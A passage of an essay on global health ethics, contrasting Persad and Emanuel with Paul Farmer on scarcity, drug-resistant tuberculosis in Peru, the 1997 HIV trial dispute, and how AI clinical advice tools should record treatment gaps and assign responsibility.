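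Persad and Emanuel argue that cheaper care often does the most good overall, and the most for equality and the worst off, because the largest gap is between people who get some treatment and those who get none. When they wrote, about 15 million of the world's 37 million people with HIV were receiving antiretroviral drugs.

They accept that some double standards are wrong. For example, some experts had wrongly assumed that African patients could not keep to a schedule of HIV drugs. But a health service that chooses a cheaper drug so that it can treat other patients with the money saved is not treating anyone as less worthy.

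### The case against

Paul Farmer, a doctor and anthropologist who co-founded the charity Partners In Health, spent much of his career attacking this way of thinking. In *Challenging Orthodoxies* (Farmer, 2008), he objects that experts judge care for the poor by whether it is "cost-effective" and "sustainable", while the poor ask for care that works. When Partners In Health began treating AIDS in rural Haiti in 1998, influential health leaders dismissed the project as neither cost-effective nor sustainable. Within a few years, the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR were paying for AIDS treatment across Africa.

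Farmer also learned from people who had less patience with the idea of appropriate technology than he did. Serendip Studio retells a story from Tracy Kidder's biography of Farmer in which, as a young man, he asks whether solid concrete latrines are appropriate technology for a poor Haitian village. The priest in charge replies furiously that the phrase means "good things for rich people and shit for the poor".

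Farmer's account of childbirth shows how tailoring advice to scarce resources could help keep them scarce. At a public maternity hospital in Malawi, two obstetricians and a handful of nurses delivered 12,000 babies a year with one operating theatre. The Boston hospital where Farmer worked delivered slightly fewer, with more than 100 obstetricians and over 40 theatres. Malawi's maternal death rate was about 1,800 per 100,000 births, compared with 17 in the United States. Farmer wished someone had told him on his first trip to Haiti, in 1983, that he would need to learn how to build operating rooms.

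An AI system advising the Malawian hospital would have to plan around its single operating theatre, and its advice might be right for every patient that night. But its logs would contain few recommendations for surgery, and an official reading them could conclude that one theatre was enough. Staff who trained with such a system might come to think so too. Farmer called the habit of assuming that money for the poor will always be short "socialization for scarcity", and *“Socialization for Scarcity” in Emergency Management* describes it as something people learn and can therefore unlearn.

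Persad and Emanuel reply that Farmer aims for equal health care when the goal should be equal health. Giving a few patients the best treatment can leave many others with nothing. They compare acting as if resources were unlimited to flying 98% of the way to Hawaii. But they agree that people should keep identifying and fighting scarcity while they distribute what is available. So their argument is about what a clinic should do with a fixed budget, while Farmer mainly objects to people who treat the budget as fixed when it isn't.

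### Drug-resistant tuberculosis in Peru

A cheap combination of drugs cures most tuberculosis, but some strains resist the two most important ones, isoniazid and rifampin. *Double Standards in Global Health* (Nicholson, Admay and colleagues, 2016) argues that between 1993 and 2002 WHO steered poor countries away from effective treatment for these strains, mainly because of its cost. WHO's director-general put the cost at up to $250,000 per patient, a figure that assumed two years in hospital. A year later, an analysis of American data put it at $6,000 to $8,000 for patients treated at home.

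The language changed along with the policy. In 1997, WHO's South-East Asia office wrote that the necessary drugs were "prohibitively expensive and unavailable" in many countries. It also described the disease itself as often "untreatable", as though the obstacle were medical rather than the price of the drugs.

Peru followed WHO's advice closely. Patients whose first treatment had failed got the same four drugs again, plus a fifth. This was worse than an ordinary second-best treatment because adding one drug to a failing combination gives the bacteria a chance to become resistant to that drug too. From 1997, patients who still had the disease got a standard 18-month course of other drugs, without tests to show which drugs would work against their strain. The course cured 48% of these patients.

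Partners In Health and its Peruvian sister organisation tried something closer to American practice in the slums of northern Lima. *Community-Based Therapy for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis in Lima, Peru* (Mitnick, Bayona and colleagues, 2003) reports on the first 75 patients, whose strains resisted a median of six drugs. A laboratory in Massachusetts tested each strain, and doctors chose at least five drugs likely to work against it. Community health workers watched patients take them at home for a median of 23 months. Patients also got some food, money and social support.

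Of the 66 patients who completed at least four months, 55 (83%) were probably cured. Another nine patients had died before then, so the success rate among all 75 was 73%. The programme had also enrolled only patients who survived the wait of about two months for their test results. *Multidrug-resistant Tuberculosis Management in Resource-limited Settings* reports that in a larger group of 508 patients in Lima, 69% were cured and 19% died. Patients weren't randomly assigned to this treatment or the standard course, so the gap between 69% and 48% may partly reflect differences between the patients. Farmer also helped evaluate his own organisation's work. Even so, these results contradict the claim that the disease was "untreatable".

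Treatment cost an average of $15,681 per patient, or about $21,000 for each probable cure in the first group. Mitnick and colleagues acknowledged that most national programmes could not afford this, but the cost had roughly halved by the time they published. *Responding to Market Failures in Tuberculosis Control* (Gupta, Kim and colleagues, 2001) describes how buyers cut the price of a course of second-line drugs by 48% to 97% by pooling their orders and bringing in competing suppliers. In 2025, Sharon Atieno reported in Science Africa that the drugs for a newer six-month treatment cost $310.

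Nicholson and colleagues conclude that WHO should have recommended the better drugs earlier, which might have brought prices down sooner. Persad and Emanuel reply that higher demand usually raises prices in the short run, and that a health service has to plan with the prices it faces now. The evidence from the tuberculosis case supports Nicholson and colleagues, but lowering prices required organised bargaining as well as demand. Manufacturers also wanted strict supervision of how patients used the drugs.

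This case is good evidence against treating a price as permanent. Much of the original policy also fails by Persad and Emanuel's own standard, because it relied on an inflated cost and took too little account of the people whom untreated patients would infect. The case does not show that every clinic should attempt the most advanced treatment. A nurse in Lima in 1996 could not have obtained the drugs or the tests without outside money, and an AI system would still have had to suggest something for her patient. But a system that followed the official guidance would have recommended the harmful retreatment, which would have passed a check against the clinic's stock.

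### The 1997 dispute over HIV trials

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine, given to the mother and then to the baby, cut transmission of HIV at birth from about 25% to 8%. The course was expensive and included a drip during labour. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses in poorer countries, mostly against a placebo.

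Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American advocacy group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They counted 16 trials in developing countries, 15 of which left some or all of the women without antiretroviral drugs, although researchers already knew of a treatment that worked. Lurie and Wolfe argued that comparing the short course with the long one would have answered the question without leaving babies unprotected. Defenders of the trials said that women in these countries would have received nothing anyway. Lurie and Wolfe replied that this local standard of care reflected drug prices, not medical judgment.

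Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials in the same journal two weeks later. They pointed out that the drug for the long course cost more than $800 per mother and baby, over 600 times Malawi's annual health spending per person. Many women also came to a clinic too late in pregnancy to start the long course, or had to breastfeed, which can transmit the virus. Health ministries needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing, and finding only that it was worse than the long course would not have answered that question.

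Both sides could point to later results. In early 1998, a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand found that a short course cut transmission from about 19% to 9%, and sponsors stopped using placebos in similar trials. Another Thai trial, reported two years later, compared four courses of different lengths without a placebo group. Its researchers dropped the shortest course early because transmission was 10.5%, compared with 4.1% for the longest. The two intermediate courses did about as well as the longest. So a trial without a placebo could also produce a practical answer, at least in Thailand, where mothers with HIV could use formula instead of breastfeeding.

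The dispute is less relevant to everyday AI advice than to research. Persad and Emanuel note that two of the main objections, that researchers exploit participants and that researchers owe participants special duties, do not apply to ordinary care. Software that recommends the only drug in the storeroom is not withholding another for an experiment.

The dispute is more relevant to testing AI. A developer who compares a system with the care a poor clinic gives today makes the same kind of comparison as the placebo trials. This can show that the system is better than nothing, which the clinic may need to know. But if the developer could easily give both groups something better, such as a phone line to a doctor, then patients usually going without it is a weak reason to withhold it.

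### Three answers for one patient

Suppose a farmer with newly diagnosed epilepsy comes to the invented rural clinic described earlier. The clinic stocks phenobarbital, a cheap drug that WHO has preferred for poor countries, although doctors consider newer drugs such as lamotrigine less toxic. The district hospital, two hours away, has lamotrigine. A system could answer in three ways.

| Form of answer | What the nurse reads | What can go wrong |
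|---|---|---|
| Feasible action alone | Start phenobarbital. | The farmer never learns of a drug he might be able to get, and nobody records that he needed it |
| Ideal alone | Start lamotrigine. | The nurse has none, so he may go home untreated |
| Feasible action, with the ideal, the gap and a threshold | Start phenobarbital today. Lamotrigine usually has fewer side effects and is available at the district hospital. Refer him if seizures continue after two months at full dose, or if drowsiness keeps him from working. Gap recorded. | The answer takes longer to read, and may prompt an expensive journey for a small benefit |

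The two-month limit is an example, and local clinicians would have to set the real one. Persad and Emanuel discuss a similar compromise, in which a health service pays for newer epilepsy drugs only for patients who do badly on phenobarbital. They are sceptical, because the money might help more people elsewhere. But with a referral threshold, the nurse at least knows when the cheap drug is no longer good enough.

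The third answer is most useful when someone can act on it. The farmer may have a cousin near the hospital who can collect the drug, or the nurse may be able to order it. Patients should also hear about the alternative before any irreversible treatment. For example, if a surgeon plans to remove a woman's whole breast because the hospital has no radiotherapy, the patient needs to know before the operation whether she could get radiotherapy in another city.

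In other cases the third answer mostly adds to people's distress. A family may sell a cow to pay for a drug that is only slightly better. To collect lamotrigine every month, the farmer would pay $180 a year in car hire, at $15 a trip, plus the price of the drug. A dying patient's relatives gain little from an unprompted description of an intensive care unit in another country. If the software reminds the nurse of the same missing machine 20 times a day, she suffers too, and she may stop reading the part of the answer that matters.

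The system can avoid most of this by separating what it displays from what it records. It should display the better option if the patient or nurse could realistically get it, if the treatment is irreversible, or if either asks. It should not guess from a name or address that a family is too poor to be told, since the audit of asthma referrals found that names and addresses can change how much models write about money. The nurse can instead ask whether the family would consider travelling and what they could pay.

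The system should record the gap for the district in every case, without extra work for the nurse. The entry needs only the missing item, what the patient got instead and whether it worked. After six months, the record might show that 40 patients would have done better on lamotrigine, and that 12 of them had to stop phenobarbital. Pharmacy records would show no demand for lamotrigine, because nobody prescribes a drug that the clinic never has. A ministry might not act on these figures, but someone at the district should at least have to respond to them.

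The "ideal" also has to be a whole plan that would help this patient, not just whatever rich hospitals do. Calling rapid fluids the ideal treatment for the children in the East African trial would be misleading, because there is only weak evidence that rapid fluids help such children even when intensive care is available.

### Who may declare something unavailable

The system stops recommending a treatment when someone lists it as unavailable, and that person may have reasons to misreport what is available. A clinic manager could list an expensive test as unavailable to protect the budget, or list a broken machine as working before an inspection. An insurer that doesn't want to pay for a treatment could describe it as unavailable. A government could save money by removing a drug from the list for rural clinics, or avoid embarrassment by keeping a drug on the list that no rural clinic has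 received for months.

Adding cost to a system's calculations creates similar temptations. Price thinks that AI should eventually weigh cost alongside health, but expects the first American systems that do so to maximise hospitals' revenue instead of reducing waste. Systems that insurers build may instead favour spending less on care.

The tuberculosis case shows how a decision about money can be mistaken for a fact about supply. The World Bank relied on WHO's advice and WHO's list of essential drugs when it approved loans, and many governments could not legally use those loans to buy drugs that were not on the list. By 2002, WHO considered cost-effectiveness when deciding what to list. Nicholson and colleagues call this circular, because a high price could keep a drug off the list even though the list was supposed to make effective drugs cheaper.

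A site description can guard against this by distinguishing "out of stock" from "not funded". The storekeeper can report that a treatment is out of stock, but an entry of "not funded" should name the body that made the decision, the price it assumed and when it will review the decision. Such an entry for drug-resistant tuberculosis in the 1990s would have shown readers that the $250,000 price was based on two years in hospital. Nobody who saves money by ruling out a treatment should be able to make that decision alone, and staff should be able to challenge the entry.

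The review date matters because prices fall. According to Persad and Emanuel, in 1997 WHO recommended ceftriaxone for bacterial meningitis in richer countries and an older, more dangerous pair of drugs in developing ones. It did not recommend ceftriaxone everywhere until 2005, after the drug had become a cheap generic. A system that learned from the 1997 advice might still recommend the older drugs.

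### Who answers for a mismatch

Price gives four reasons to doubt that health workers will be a sufficient safeguard against bad advice. They often don't know the best treatment themselves. They tend to defer to software even when they have grounds to think it is wrong, and to overlook problems that it doesn't flag. Their skills may fade as they rely on it more. And the clinics that would benefit most from AI often have no expert. The later studies in Kenya and Nigeria support the point about deference.

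Warning labels have problems too. Price points out that nobody yet knows which facts would let a buyer predict how well a system will work in a new clinic, and that doctors routinely use drugs and devices in ways the label doesn't cover. If poor clinics obeyed a label restricting a system to hospitals like the one where it was trained, they would get no benefit from it. A label listing the staff and equipment each recommendation depends on would be more useful, because a clinic could still use the recommendations it has the resources to follow.

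Price has more hope for better data and stronger regulation. Governments could pay for computers, record-keeping staff and common data standards in poorer clinics. Price suggests following the example of All of Us, an American research programme that planned to collect health data from more than a million people, half of them from groups that medical research has traditionally neglected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also require developers to show that a system works in low-resource settings before approving it. This might require extra clinical trials at first, but it would give developers a reason to invest in data from those settings.

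These remedies can go too far. A system trained only in rural Indian health centres would suit other rural Indian health centres, but it would learn nothing from doctors with more training and equipment. If a regulator demanded identical performance everywhere, developers might avoid building systems that recommend PET scans, even for hospitals with a scanner. Price also warns against rejecting a useful system because it is imperfect, when many patients now have no expert care. *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence* (2022) likewise argues that medical AI could do the most good in poorer countries, where careless use is also most dangerous.

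WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text, divides responsibility among developers, governments and the organisations that deploy the models. It asks developers to involve health workers and patients from the start. It says governments should have an agency assess systems before use, and independent auditors should check large deployments afterwards and publish their findings. Organisations should not use a model if its training data or assumptions make it unsuitable. A small clinic could judge this only if the developer had disclosed those assumptions. The guidance is not binding.

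The European Union's binding AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under the 2024 law, the rules for AI in medical devices would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the timetable in force. Article 10 addresses contextual bias more directly than anything the FDA required when Price was writing. But it concerns data, and a developer could have excellent records of a district's patients without knowing whether the pharmacy has any drugs. It also offers little protection to a clinic in Uganda using a system that nobody sells in Europe.

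When a patient comes to harm, Price expects the law to go on holding health workers responsible for the final decision. That is reasonable for a specialist who can judge the advice, but much less so for a nurse working alone with software that someone else chose. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the facts they control. Suppose a clinic's laboratory has closed, and a patient dies after a nurse there follows advice to give a drug that needs regular blood tests. The developer should answer for the death if it never listed the tests as a requirement. If it did list them, but a manager had left the laboratory marked as open, the manager should answer. If the manager had reported the closure but the district had not updated the system, the district should. The nurse should answer only if she knew about the closure, understood the danger and had something safer to offer.

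Investigators can work this out only if the software saves the site description as it was at that visit, the advice it gave, and the name of the person who made each entry. Otherwise, a manager could correct the laboratory's entry the next morning, and it would look as if the nurse had ignored the corrected entry.
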